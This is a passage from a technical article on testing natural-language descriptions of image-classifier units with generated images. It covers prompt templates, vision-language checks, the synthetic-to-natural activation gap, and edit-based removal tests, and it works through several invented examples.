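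Blaming the description when SDXL fails to draw it also affects comparisons between methods, because CLIP-Dissect and INVERT could choose class names, which SDXL draws well, while MILAN wrote free text. If every phrase that SDXL can't draw counts as a bad description, methods score higher for naming objects that are easy to photograph, even when the unit responds to a colour or an edge. Kopf and colleagues suggest that more specialised generators may help.

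### Prompt templates and a second generator

Kopf and colleagues chose CoSy's templates by testing five wordings on two image generators, SDXL and Stable Cascade. They made 50 images per wording for each of 50 object classes from ImageNet and 50 scene classes from Places365. The table gives the average CLIP similarity between these images and photographs of the same class.

| Template | Objects, SDXL | Objects, Stable Cascade | Scenes, SDXL | Scenes, Stable Cascade |
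|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a …" | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| "a painting of …" | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| "photo of …" | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| "realistic photo of …" | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| "realistic photo of a close up of …" | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

Only the painting template differs clearly from the rest. For the same generator and dataset, the other templates differ in similarity by at most 0.02, while similarity varies by about 0.08 from class to class. Measured by Euclidean distance instead, "photo of" was slightly better than the close-up template for objects with SDXL. The results support using photographic wording, but they hardly support choosing one photographic template over another, or SDXL over Stable Cascade.

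They also give little evidence about whether the images follow the prompt. Class names are easy prompts to follow, and CLIP similarity can stay high when an image shows the wrong number of objects or arranges them incorrectly. A better way to choose a template for hidden units would be to measure how often the images show the concept when the prompts use the kinds of phrases that description methods write.

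Broad descriptions also pose a problem because Kopf and colleagues found that images for broad terms were no more varied than images for "ladybug" or "pug". They suspect that the generator's randomness setting affects variety more than the breadth of the prompt does. Fifty images for "animal" may therefore cover as small a range as fifty for "pug", although the description is much broader. The evidence is thin because it comes from only two starting words, but it fits the Belgian shepherd example.

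### Inspecting, filtering and reporting

The easiest remedy is to look at some of the images. A layer of 2,048 units with 50 images each gives 102,400 images, so a person can check only a sample, for example ten images for each of 30 randomly chosen descriptions, plus more for descriptions with surprising scores. The inspector should write down beforehand what counts as showing the concept and should not see the activations. Even if all ten images for a description show the concept, the true failure rate could be as high as about 26%, since a generator with that failure rate would still produce ten good images about 5% of the time (0.74^10 ≈ 0.05).

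A researcher can check every image with a vision-language model. Asking one question per requirement works best. *Skill-Aligned Annotation for Reliable Evaluation in Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) pairs each skill with a yes-or-no question, such as "Is there exactly one cat in the image?" or "Is the cup on top of the book?" Elfatairy and colleagues compared eight such models with the majority verdict of three people on 600 images, using Cohen's κ, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance and is 100 for perfect agreement. All eight models agreed more with the majority when asked separate questions. The best model, Qwen3-VL-32B, scored 48.2 when it judged the whole prompt at once and 74.3 with separate questions. Each person's agreement with the majority of the other two averaged 65.6.

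For "a non-wooden bench", the question should be "Is the bench wooden?", with "no" as the right answer. Asking "Is the bench non-wooden?" instead lowered κ for every model, by up to 18.8 points.

*GenOlympiad* (2026) reports higher agreement for a more elaborate procedure, which matched people's pass-or-fail verdicts on 95.3% of 365 questions. On 117 questions whose answers depend on particular evidence in the image, a model's direct answers matched people's only 68.4% of the time. Adding a step that grounds the answer in this evidence raised agreement to 91.5%.

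An imperfect check still helps. If 30 of 100 images for "white areas" show a white area, and the model accepts 80% of those and 10% of the others, it accepts 24 good images and 7 bad ones. The share of images that show a white area, q, then rises from 0.30 to 0.77. With a true AUC of 0.98, the score rises from 0.64 to 0.87.

The report should then give the score on all images, the score on the accepted images, and the share accepted. Here are four invented cases:

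| Description | AUC, all images | AUC, accepted images | Share accepted | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "white areas" | 0.64 | 0.97 | 30% | Right, but rarely drawn |
| "flowers" | 0.55 | 0.56 | 96% | Wrong |
| "curved edge" | 0.52 | too few images | 4% | Not tested |
| "horse" | 0.88 | 0.88 | 100% | Right, or helped by riders |

Without the share of images accepted, the descriptions "flowers" and "curved edge" would look equally wrong. A researcher who needs 50 accepted images can keep generating until there are enough. If 30% are accepted, that takes about 167 images, or about 13 minutes per description on Kopf and colleagues' hardware.

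Filtering slightly changes what the score measures, because a checking model accepts a large, typical wheel more readily than a half-hidden one. The filtered score therefore describes the response to clear examples, which probably activate a wheel unit more. As with comparison images, the filter must not use the unit's activations.

If most images still fail, another generator may draw the concept better. FLUX.1 Dev is much better than SDXL at counting on GenEval but worse at colours, so switching generators can fix one failure and cause another. In Elfatairy and colleagues' tests, FLUX.2-dev was the best model for a single positive statement and Janus-Pro-7B for a single negated one. The researcher should report the score for each generator, since picking the highest would favour a description that scored well once by chance. Looking at the images usually shows why two generators give very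 different scores.

Some systems have a language model expand the prompt before generating an image. With this step, Qwen-Image's score on GenEval's position prompts rose from 76% to 87%. Expanding the prompt is risky when testing a unit, because it can add details that aren't in the description, and the unit may respond to those.

### When the checking model misses the same errors

A check adds little if the checking model makes the same mistakes as the generator. SDXL uses text encoders from the CLIP family. If CLIP treats "Belgian shepherd" as another name for a Groenendael, SDXL will draw Groenendaels and a CLIP-based check will approve them. CLIP-Dissect also uses CLIP to write its descriptions, so one model could influence the description, the image and the check. The same problem arises with negation, since Elfatairy and colleagues cite earlier research in which CLIP-type models did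 little better than chance on captions with negations.

In newer systems, the image generator and the judge can overlap even more directly. Qwen-Image processes its prompts with the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which is also one of the eight models that Elfatairy and colleagues tested as judges. Anyone who used it to check Qwen-Image's pictures would have the same network interpret the prompt and grade the result.

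Checking models can also miss small errors. Abraham and colleagues had GPT-4o, a model from 2024, judge whether pictures satisfied their prompts, and measured with AUC how well its scores separated correct pictures from incorrect ones. The AUC was 0.80 to 0.92 for pictures from two open models, which often had missing or deformed objects. It was only 0.54 to 0.68 for pictures from GPT-Image-2 and Gemini-3-Pro-Image, which had errors such as swapping left and right. CLIP similarity was near chance for all four generators. So a better generator doesn't make the check easier, because the remaining errors are the ones the checking model is worst at spotting. Newer judges may do better than GPT-4o, as *GenOlympiad*'s results suggest, though its questions and images were different.

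Agreement between several checking models is weak evidence that they are right. In *GenOlympiad*, three of them gave the same answer more than 96% of the time, but models trained on similar data can make the same mistakes. Object detectors also miss objects in dense crowds. One detector, Grounding DINO, counted fewer objects in pictures from a FLUX.2 model when the prompt asked for 25 than when it asked for 12, although people saw more. Wadhwa and colleagues combined three detectors, and using any one of them alone changed their overall score by at least 0.10.

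Abraham and colleagues used a check that is less prone to the same errors. They detected the objects in each picture, labelled their attributes and used a logic program to test whether the picture followed the rule. This separated correct from incorrect pictures with an AUC of 0.88 to 0.98 across all four generators. However, their scenes contained only a few simple shapes, and the labelling step itself used CLIP.

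A researcher can test how reliable a checking model is on a particular description by including images that don't match it. For "Malinois", the researcher collects 50 photographs of Malinois and 50 of Groenendaels, and asks the model whether each one shows a Malinois. If the model accepts 48 of the Malinois and 3 of the Groenendaels, it can filter the generated images. If it accepts 40 of the Groenendaels, a person has to check the images.

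## Checking whether units respond to generated images as to photographs

Even if a person confirms that all fifty images generated for the description "wheel" show a wheel, the unit may respond to them more strongly or more weakly than to wheels in photographs. This difference is the synthetic-to-natural gap. People mostly use classifiers on photographs, so they learn little about what the classifier does from a description that fits a unit's responses only to generated images.

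Two studies directly compared units' responses to generated images and to photographs of the same thing. In one, units responded slightly more to the generated images. In the other, most units responded less to them.

### Output units of ImageNet classifiers

Kopf and colleagues compared units' responses to generated images and photographs in 2024 as one of their checks on CoSy. For each of four ImageNet classifiers, they chose 50 classes at random, generated 50 images per class, and recorded how strongly the class's output unit responded to those images and to photographs of the class. They then computed the mean activation difference between the two sets for each class. A positive value means that the generated images activate the unit more.

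The median over the classes was slightly above 0 in all four networks. Kopf and colleagues considered the gap small because 0 lay within one standard deviation of the results. They also plotted the "coffee mug" output of ResNet18, and the two sets of activations overlapped heavily.

The standard-deviation argument doesn't rule out a real average gap. Suppose the 50 differences had a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.5 (invented numbers). Zero would lie within one standard deviation of the mean, but the standard error of the mean would be only about 0.07 (0.5/√50), so the average gap would clearly be real. Individual classes would range from about −0.6 to 1.4, and someone who tests a single unit needs to know this range more than the median. The gap hardly matters for CoSy's own check, because correct class names scored far above random ones.

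Output units are also probably the least likely to respond differently to generated images and photographs. Training pushes the "coffee mug" output towards a high value for every mug in the training set, whatever the lighting, background or camera, but it doesn't push hidden units to ignore these differences.

### Hidden units of a scene classifier

In *Do CNNs Internally Represent Real and Fake Images Differently?* (August 2026), Moumita Sen Sarma, Pascal Hitzler and Eugene Vasserman trained InceptionV3, a convolutional network, to recognise scenes in SUN2012, a collection of photographs in which people have labelled the objects. They then recorded the responses of the 64 hidden units in its last dense layer to 793 photographs and to generated counterparts of each.

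Two methods produced the generated counterparts of the photographs. In text-only generation, Stable Diffusion XL received a prompt with the type of scene and the objects labelled in the photograph. In image-guided generation, Stable Diffusion 1.5 added a moderate amount of noise to the photograph and then removed the noise, following a prompt with the same list of objects. This keeps most of the layout and changes the details.

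With text-only generation, 42 of the 64 units had a lower average activation on the generated images than on the photographs, and with image-guided generation, 53 did. These counts include every unit whose average fell at all. The largest drop was about 0.60, and the smallest with image-guided generation was 0.003.

### An effect size that follows from the design

The third of the study's four hypotheses is that generated images fail to activate the units that a photograph activates strongly. Its effect size was 1.000, the highest possible value. Sen Sarma and colleagues called a unit activated if it reached at least 80% of its maximum over all the photographs. For each photograph, they counted how many of the activated units its generated counterpart also activated.

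Suppose a photograph activates units 3, 17 and 40, so its count is 3. The generated image ties if it activates all three and loses if it activates fewer. Activating another unit, such as 22, doesn't raise its count. The statistical test ignores ties, so every pair that enters it is a loss for the generated image, and the effect size is 1.000 whatever the generated images look like. If the researchers had started from the units that the generated image activates, the photographs would have lost every pair that wasn't a tie.

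The study's controls confirm this. Sen Sarma and colleagues repeated the tests with photographs altered by JPEG compression, mild blur or stronger blur, and the effect size was 1.000 in all three cases.

The average counts are more informative. A photograph activated 0.80 units on average. Its compressed copy activated 0.48 of these, the image-guided counterpart 0.16 and the text-only counterpart 0.06. But these averages still overstate the gap between photographs and generated images, because the comparison starts from photographs on which a unit was unusually active. A second photograph of the same kind of scene would usually activate the unit less than the first, too. The study didn't test second photographs, so it can't separate the effect of generating an image from the effect of using a different picture.

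One of the two versions of the second hypothesis has the same problem. Among units that the photograph already activated, the photograph produced higher activation than the generated image in 96% of pairs for text-only generation and 92% for image-guided generation.

### Units chosen by their labels

In the other version, Sen Sarma and colleagues chose units by their descriptions. For a photograph with a labelled toilet, they looked at the units described as "toilet", however strongly the photograph activated them. Choosing units this way biases the comparison much less. The photograph activated the unit more strongly than the generated image in 66% of pairs for text-only generation and 74% for image-guided generation.

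They ran the same comparison on the compressed and blurred photographs. They then repeated it with 1,370 photographs from another scene collection (ADE20K), another network (ResNet50V2) and an additional generator (FLUX.1). The table gives the share of label-matched pairs in which the original photograph had the higher activation, where 50% means no gap. The last column counts the units whose average fell.

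| Photographs compared with | Photograph higher | Units with a lower average |
|---|---|---|
| **SUN2012, InceptionV3** | | |
| Stable Diffusion XL, text only | 65.7% | 42 of 64 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, image-guided | 74.0% | 53 of 64 |
| JPEG compression | 47.8% | 12 of 64 |
| Mild blur | 50.8% | 22 of 64 |
| Stronger blur | 57.1% | 37 of 64 |
| **ADE20K, ResNet50V2** | | |
| Stable Diffusion, text only | 71.8% | 38 of 64 |
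| Stable Diffusion, image-guided | 53.6% | 37 of 64 |
| FLUX.1, text only | 69.2% | 34 of 64 |
| FLUX.1, image-guided | 57.2% | 31 of 64 |

Compression and mild blur barely changed the responses of label-matched units, so a slight loss of quality can't explain the gap. Stronger blur lowered those responses, but less than generation did in the same network. Stronger blur and text-only generation had similar effects on the number of strongly activated units per image. Among pairs whose counts differed, the photograph had more such units in 60.6% of pairs for blur and 60.0% for text-only generation.

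The number of units whose responses fell is hard to interpret on its own. With no effect, one might expect about 32 of 64 units to fall, but compression lowered only 12, so units in this layer tend to rise and fall together. With FLUX.1, about half fell. However, 15 and 14 of the 20 units whose labels the researchers had confirmed on other photographs fell, which suggests that the loss in that network particularly affected the labelled concepts.

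### Were the objects in the generated scenes?

The comparison by label assumes that both images show the labelled object. A person has marked the object in the photograph, but the paper reports no such check for the generated images, and some of them probably lack the object. The text-only prompts ask for whole lists of objects, and generators often leave some out. The prompts also use the word "interior" for every scene, although unit labels such as "snowy mountain" and "skyscraper" suggest that many of the scenes were outdoors.

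A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose the generator leaves the labelled object out of 35% of the images, and the photograph then has the higher activation in 95% of pairs. In the remaining pairs, suppose the unit responds equally to both images, so the photograph is higher half the time. The photograph would be higher in

0.35 × 0.95 + 0.65 × 0.50 = 0.66

of all pairs. This is the result for text-only generation, without any difference in how the unit responds to a generated object and a photographed one.

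Missing objects can't easily explain the 74% for image-guided generation, because these images keep most of the photograph's content. Sen Sarma and colleagues instead point to visible distortions, which they found mainly in low-resolution photographs. On ADE20K, image-guided images came much closer to the photographs than text-only images did. If generation itself were the main cause of the gap, both kinds of image should have been affected. The result fits better with differences in content between the text-only images and the photographs.

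A lower response may also mean that the label is wrong. Sen Sarma and colleagues derived the labels from photographs, in which toilets usually appear with tiled walls. If a unit labelled "toilet" responds to the tiles instead, a generated bathroom with painted walls will activate it less. The gap would then be a correct result of a sufficiency test, and attributing it to the generator would mean keeping a wrong label.

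The two studies don't contradict each other, because they tested different kinds of images and units. Kopf and colleagues generated close-ups of one object for units trained to recognise that object, while Sen Sarma and colleagues generated rooms and streets for hidden units that may respond to one small thing in them. Most tests of neuron descriptions use generated close-ups on hidden units, a combination neither study measured.

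### Where a gap can come from

Even if the image shows exactly what the description says, at least four properties of generated images can change a unit's activation.

**Decoder traces.** The decoder that turns the compressed picture into pixels can leave faint patterns. *Learning on Less* (2024) describes a detector of generated images built on a network trained on photographs. Maps of the detector's response were almost empty for photographs and strong for images from several generators. A network trained on photographs can therefore pick up differences that reveal an image's source, but the detector learned to use these differences, so the maps don't show how much they affect an ordinary unit.

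A tester can measure how a generator's compression and decoding affect a unit by passing a photograph through the encoder and then straight through the decoder, without adding noise or a prompt. The result shows the same scene, so any change in activation must come from those two steps. The image-guided images on ADE20K also went through this process, and the photograph had the higher activation in only 54% and 57% of label-matched pairs, so the traces it left probably had a small effect in that network.

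Strong guidance makes colours and contrast harsher, which could raise the activation of a unit that responds to edges or saturated colours. Neither study tested this separately. Sen Sarma and colleagues asked for "natural lighting, high detail, sharp focus" in their text-only prompts, which describes a professional picture better than a snapshot, and they list style and lighting among the differences that future work should examine. One can test for an effect by shifting and rescaling the red, green and blue values of the generated images to match the averages and standard deviations of the photographs. If the activations move towards those on the photographs, colour or contrast caused part of the gap.

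Generated images can differ from photographs in composition. A generator prompted for a close-up of a wheel puts one large wheel in the middle, while the wheels in a street photograph are small and near the edge. Because the unit's activation is averaged over its activation map, the larger wheel scores higher even if the unit responds to both in the same way. Recording the map's maximum as well as its average reveals this, since the maximum would then be the same for both wheels.

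Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Images for Model Training ... for Now*, generated images of the ImageNet classes with 54 combinations of generator, prompt and guidance strength. They measured how well a classifier trained on photographs recognised the images, and how much its features varied within a class. Stronger guidance made the images easier to recognise but less varied, and three generators showed a similar trade-off. A tester can therefore raise the score of a class name used as a unit's description by increasing the guidance, without learning more about how the unit responds to photographs.

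The main effect of low variety in generated images is a narrower spread of activations than on photographs. Fan and colleagues got more varied images from prompts that combined the class name with captions of real photographs than from the class name alone.

### How classifiers score on generated images

In *Leaving Reality to Imagination*, Bansal and Grover (2023) tested classifiers on 50,000 photographs from ImageNet and 50,000 images of the same classes generated by Stable Diffusion 1.5. The table gives the share of images each classifier labeled correctly. The filtered columns exclude every image with low CLIP similarity to the phrase "a photo of a" followed by its class name.

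| Classifier | Photographs | Generated | Photographs, filtered | Generated, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt-101 | 79.3% | 55.9% | 90.8% | 73.2% |
| ViT-L/14 | 88.5% | 66.2% | 94.4% | 82.3% |
| MaxViT-XL | 88.3% | 68.6% | 94.5% | 79.9% |
| CLIP, adapted to ImageNet | 81.3% | 64.1% | 90.7% | 78.4% |
| CLIP, without ImageNet training | 68.3% | 71.9% | 83.1% | 85.6% |
| ResNeXt-101, trained on both kinds | 80.4% | 89.0% | 91.0% | 97.0% |

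The first four classifiers' accuracy was between 17 and 23 percentage points lower on generated images. Filtering the images reduced the drop for ResNeXt-101 from 23.4 to 17.6 points, so images that didn't show the class properly account for some of the drop.

The last row shows that most of the generated images contain enough information to identify the class, since a network trained on such images recognised 89% of them. But this network may also have learned patterns specific to the generator. If Stable Diffusion always draws a machine for "crane", a network trained on its pictures will learn to label machines "crane", even those that belong to a different class. The gap is wider in the other direction, where a ResNeXt-50 trained only on generated images recognised 32.4% of photographs, against 78.4% for one trained on photographs.

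Of the classifiers not trained on generated images, only CLIP without ImageNet training did better on them than on photographs. It classifies an image by comparing it with the text of each class name. Stable Diffusion 1.5 encodes its prompts with CLIP's text encoder, so the two models tend to associate a word with similar images. Bansal and Grover describe this as "cyclic consistent". For the same reason, a unit inside CLIP's image network may respond better to generated images of its description than to photographs.

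These losses look much larger than the small gap that Kopf and colleagues found, and they go in the opposite direction. The images explain part of the difference. Bansal and Grover used an older generator and 80 prompt templates, some of which ask for sketches and other renditions, while Kopf and colleagues asked a newer generator for realistic close-ups. The two results also use different measures. Accuracy depends on which class scores highest, so a classifier can mislabel an image of a coffee mug even when its "coffee mug" output is as high as usual, if its "cup" output is higher. The accuracy numbers date from 2023, and a current generator with photographic prompts would probably give a smaller loss.

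### What people learn from optimised images

The gap between generated images and photographs is most extreme for activation maximisation, the search for images that strongly activate a unit. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) built networks in which this search produces patterns unrelated to how the network processes photographs. They also found that ordinary networks process the optimised images very differently from normal input. A unit can therefore respond strongly to an optimised image through processing that never occurs with photographs.

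*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested how much people can learn from optimised images. Participants saw reference images for one channel of an ImageNet classifier, which were either optimised images or photographs that activated the channel strongly or weakly. They then chose which of two new photographs would activate the channel more.

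Participants were right 82% of the time with optimised images as references and 92% with photographs. Without references, they were close to the 50% expected by chance. Their correct answers were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. When they saw only one strongly activating reference, accuracy was 65% with optimised images and 73% with photographs. The first experiment had only 10 participants, but a second with 23 gave the same result, and people who knew vision networks did no better than others.

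The photographs had an advantage over the optimised images because they came from the same dataset as the new photographs people had to choose between. If a unit responds to grass and its top photographs all show lawns with dogs, a person who wrongly concludes "dogs" will often still choose correctly. The task was also easy, since one of the two new photographs always activated the channel very strongly and the other very weakly. So the study shows that optimised images are worse than photographs for predicting which photographs a unit responds to most strongly, but it doesn't show whether people understood which part of the picture mattered.

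*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021) describes a harder task, in which participants see two copies of a photograph, each with a patch covering a different part, and choose the copy in which the patch changes the unit's activation less. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) reports an experiment with this kind of task and 191 participants. The experiment compared three kinds of optimised image with a condition that had no reference images. It did not include photographs as references, so it can't show whether optimised images are better than photographs, the simplest alternative.

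Images generated from a description are less prone to this problem because they depend only on the text. A gap between a unit's responses to generated images and to photographs is more likely with methods that use the unit's activation to steer a diffusion model.

### Four groups of images

A tester can measure the gap between a unit's responses to photographs and to generated images with four groups of images: photographs with the concept, photographs without it, generated images with the concept, and generated images without it.

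1. Collect photographs that show the concept, for example from a labelled dataset or a web search, and other photographs that don't. Don't use the unit's activations to choose them. The top-activating images would produce the same bias as the third hypothesis above.
2. Have a vision-language model write a caption for each photograph, without telling it the description, and generate one image from each caption.
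3. Check all four groups for the concept in the same way. If a generated image lacks it, remove the image and its photograph.
4. Run the unit on the images and average the activations in each group.

Captions make the generated images similar in content to the photographs, including the background. This helps measure the gap between a unit's responses to the two kinds of image, but it doesn't test whether the background matters. For that, the tester should vary the background, as in any other sufficiency test.

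Write P₁ and P₀ for the average activation on photographs with and without the concept, and G₁ and G₀ for the averages on generated images. The effect of the concept is P₁ − P₀ in photographs and G₁ − G₀ in generated images. The difference between these two effects is

difference of differences = (G₁ − G₀) − (P₁ − P₀)

A value near 0 means that the concept changes the activation by the same amount in both kinds of image.

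CoSy compares generated images of the concept with ordinary photographs, so its scores rest on G₁ − P₀. This can be split into two parts:

G₁ − P₀ = (G₁ − G₀) + (G₀ − P₀)

The first part is the effect of the concept in generated images. The second is the effect of the images being generated rather than photographed, which is unrelated to the description. The table shows invented activations for four units.

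| Description | P₁ | P₀ | G₁ | G₀ | Effect in photographs | Effect in generated images | Difference of differences | G₁ − P₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "wheel" | 5.0 | 0.5 | 4.4 | 0.6 | 4.5 | 3.8 | −0.7 | 3.9 |
| "snow" | 3.0 | 1.0 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 3.5 |
| "lamp" | 0.6 | 0.5 | 2.6 | 2.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 2.1 |
| "coin" | 1.0 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 4.0 |

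The description "wheel" fits both kinds of image, though the effect is slightly weaker in generated ones. For "snow", every generated image activates the unit by 1.5 more than a photograph does, whether or not it shows snow. The description is still right, but G₁ − P₀ overstates the effect by almost a factor of two.

The description "lamp" is wrong, because lamps don't change the unit's activation in either photographs or generated images. But the unit responds to something that all the generated images share, so G₁ − P₀ is 2.1. If the activations on ordinary photographs have a standard deviation of 0.5, the mean activation difference would be 4.2, which is higher than the 3.85 average for CLIP-Dissect's descriptions of ResNet18 in CoSy's 2024 benchmark.

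For "coin", there is a real gap between generated images and photographs in the unit's response to the concept. Generated coins activate the unit strongly and photographed coins hardly do, which gives a difference of differences of 3.5. The unit may respond to large round shapes, which appear in a generated close-up of a coin but not in a photograph of coins on a table. Comparing the highest values in the activation maps, or cropping the photographs around the coins, would test this.

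The difference of differences is quite noisy because it combines four averages. With 50 images in each group and a standard deviation of 1.5 within each group, each average has an uncertainty of about 0.21 (1.5/√50), and the difference of differences has an uncertainty of about 0.42. The −0.7 for "wheel" could therefore be due to chance. Halving the uncertainty takes 200 images per group, or more if the images resemble each other. A bootstrap that draws each photograph together with the images generated from its caption gives a better estimate of the uncertainty, because their activations tend to be high or low together.

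An activation difference of 0.7 is large for a unit whose activations range from 0 to 1 and small for one whose activations reach 20. Dividing the difference by the standard deviation of the unit's activations on ordinary photographs allows comparison between units.

### Comparing many concepts at once

Testing one concept shows the gap for that concept only. Often the tester wants to know whether generated images rank different concepts in the same order as photographs do, for instance to choose between "wheel" and "truck". For this, take a list of concepts for which photographs exist, compute the unit's average activation on the photographs and the generated images of each one, and correlate the two lists. Here are six concepts for a wheel unit, again with invented numbers:

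| Concept | Photographs | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Wheel | 4.0 | 5.6 |
| Truck | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| Bicycle | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Coin | 0.4 | 3.4 |
| Dog | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Flowers | 0.1 | 0.7 |

The correlation is 0.85, or 0.98 without the coin. Generated images give higher values for every concept, but the correlation does not reflect such a shift, so it should be reported together with the difference of differences. The coin is the main problem because it ranks above the bicycle in generated images and well below it in photographs. A method that uses generated images to choose among descriptions might therefore choose "coin" over "bicycle".

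The list needs concepts that activate the unit moderately, such as the truck and the bicycle. If it contained only wheels and a hundred unrelated things, the point for wheels alone could make the correlation high. A rank correlation, which uses only the order of the concepts, is less sensitive to a single extreme point.

Activations vary even between photographs of the same concept, which limits how high the correlation with generated images can get. Splitting each concept's photographs into two halves and correlating the average activations for one half with those for the other gives an estimate of this limit. If two halves of 25 photographs each correlate at 0.88, a correlation of 0.85 with 25 generated images is nearly as good as possible, but if they correlate at 0.99, 0.85 shows a clear gap. The split also shows how much the activation changes when the picture changes but the content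 stays the same, a comparison missing from the study of scene classifiers.

A high correlation for one unit doesn't mean that other units will have one too. Units in early layers respond to textures and colours, which a generator may change while leaving the objects recognisable. The comparison should therefore include units from the layer under study.

### Concepts without photographs

Generated images are most useful for things that photographs rarely show, such as a wheel made of glass, but the four-group test is impossible for these. A tester can often still take a few photographs. For example, photographing a wheel against a white wall takes only a bicycle and a phone, and ten photographs are enough to notice if a unit doesn't respond to them at all.

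If photographs of a concept can't be obtained, the tester can estimate its effect in photographs from related concepts that have them. Suppose the tester has measured 30 such concepts, including "rubber wheel", "wooden wheel" and "glass vase", and divided each one's effect in generated images by its effect in photographs. If the middle 90% of these ratios lie between 0.7 and 1.6, and generated glass wheels raise the activation by 4.0, then photographs of glass wheels would probably raise it by between 2.5 (4.0/1.6) and 5.7 (4.0/0.7). The description passes even at the lower end. If generated glass wheels raised the activation by only 0.6, the lower end would be about 0.4, which may be too small to distinguish from noise.

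The estimate assumes that the new concept behaves like the others. This is doubtful for very unusual things, because the generator was trained on few or no pictures of them. Fan and colleagues attribute the weakness of classifiers trained on generated images mainly to concepts that generators can't generate properly. The ratios should therefore come from the most similar concepts available, and from the rarest ones that still have photographs.

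Repeating the test with a second generator that has a different decoder provides a further check. If glass wheels from Stable Diffusion XL and FLUX.1 both raise the activation by about 4, traces left by one decoder are an unlikely cause. However, both generators were trained on similar pictures and may tend to produce large, centred objects. Another option is to replace only the wheel in a photograph with a generated one, which keeps the real background and camera.

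Some descriptions name a simple pattern, such as "a curved edge between light and dark". Photographs are full of such edges but always contain other things too. The tester can crop small patches around these edges and compare the unit's responses to them with its responses to drawn or generated edges.

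## Removing or adding a concept by editing an image

Generated images of wheels differ from ordinary photographs in lighting, composition and background as well as in showing wheels. Adding or removing wheels in a photograph can leave everything else the same, which makes a change in the neuron's activation easier to attribute to the wheels. But editing programs rarely change only what the researcher asked for, so the test also has to measure the unwanted changes.

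### The steps of an edit test

To test the description "wheel" by removing wheels, a researcher can proceed as follows:

1. Choose photographs that show wheels and cover the unit's range of activations, for example ten from each quarter of the range.
2. Remove the wheels from each photograph with an editing program.
3. Make control edits of the same photographs with the same program. One passes the photograph through the program unchanged, and another removes an unrelated object of about the same size.
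4. Run every version through the network. For each photograph, subtract the activation after the wheel removal from the activation after the unrelated removal.
5. Average these differences, and look at how they vary with the original activation.

Testing removal only on the top-activating photographs would exaggerate its effect, because almost any change to them lowers the activation. It also wouldn't show whether wheels matter at ordinary activations. Photographs with an activation of zero can't be used to test removal, because after ReLU the value can't fall any further, but they are good starting points for insertion.

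Comparing each photograph with its own edit removes most of the noise. Suppose a neuron's activations have a standard deviation of 2.0 across photographs. The difference between the averages of two unrelated sets of 40 photographs would have a standard error of about 0.45 (2.0 × √(2/40)). If the differences between each photograph and its edit have a standard deviation of 0.8, their average over 40 pairs has a standard error of about 0.13 (0.8/√40).

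### Why the effect is 4.6 and not 6.0

Suppose a unit's activation is 8.0 on a photograph of a street, and removing the wheels lowers it to 2.0. Part of that 6.0 drop probably comes from the editing itself, because passing the same photograph through the editor unchanged lowers the activation to 7.1, and removing a litter bin lowers it to 6.6.

Regenerating the picture therefore lowers the activation by 0.9 even when nothing is removed. Cutting out an object and filling the gap lowers it by another 0.5. Removing the wheels involves both steps, so the fair comparison is with the photograph with the litter bin removed. The effect of the wheels is 6.6 − 2.0 = 4.6.

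The control matters most when the description is wrong. Another unit, also described as "wheel", might have activations of 8.0 on the original, 5.0 after an unchanged pass, 3.1 without the litter bin and 2.9 without the wheels. The controlled effect is only 0.2, although the raw drop of 5.1 would seem to support the description.

The table continues the first example with three more photographs. All the numbers are invented.

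| Photograph | Original | Unchanged pass | Unrelated object removed | Wheels removed | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8.0 | 7.1 | 6.6 | 2.0 | 4.6 |
| B | 6.0 | 5.6 | 5.3 | 1.4 | 3.9 |
| C | 4.0 | 3.8 | 3.9 | 1.2 | 2.7 |
| D | 2.0 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 |

The average effect is 3.05, compared with a raw drop of 3.6. Most of the drop caused by editing itself occurs in photograph A, as expected if A's activation was unusually high to begin with. Wheels account for about 70% of the activation in A, B and C and about half in D, so the description also holds well below the top of the unit's activation range. If only A had shown an effect, "wheel" would describe little more than the unit's extreme responses.

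The subtraction assumes that the editor lowers every activation by the same amount. If it instead scales every activation down by the same factor, the wheels would account for 70% of the activation (4.6/6.6) in the unedited photograph too, or 5.6 out of 8.0. Reporting both the difference and the percentage lets readers see how much the result depends on this assumption.

The control object can also be a poor choice. If the unit responds weakly to litter bins, part of the 0.5 is a real response and 4.6 is too low. Using a few different control objects per photograph reduces this risk. They should be about as large as the wheels and have similarly complicated backgrounds, since filling in a plain wall is much easier than rebuilding the underside of a bus.

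### What each editing method preserves and damages

| Method | Preserves | Damages | Matching control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked inpainting | Everything outside the mask, if the program puts the original pixels back | Background inside the mask; shadows and reflections outside it may remain | Inpaint a mask of the same size elsewhere |
| Instruction-based editing | Usually the layout; often corrects shadows | Possibly colour, sharpness, framing or other objects | Ask for the removal of something unrelated |
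| Inversion with a changed prompt | Pose and layout | Fine detail; attributes that tend to occur with the concept | Change an unrelated word in the prompt |
| Pasting | Every pixel outside the patch | Adds hard edges, wrong lighting and wrong scale | Paste a patch of the same size without the concept |

Inpainting is the easiest method to check, because the researcher uses a mask to set which part of the image may change. But many inpainting models work on a compressed version of the image, so pixels outside the mask also change slightly unless the program copies the originals back.

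Instruction-based editing avoids the need to draw masks, but its results need more checking. *LINE* removed concepts from highly activating images with Qwen-Image-Edit-2511, using the command "Remove the … from the image". In its printed examples for a ResNet50, the concept remained in two images for one unit and in one image for another. Removal mostly worked for a third unit, but the unit's activation rose in one of six images. The paper recommends inspecting the results by hand.

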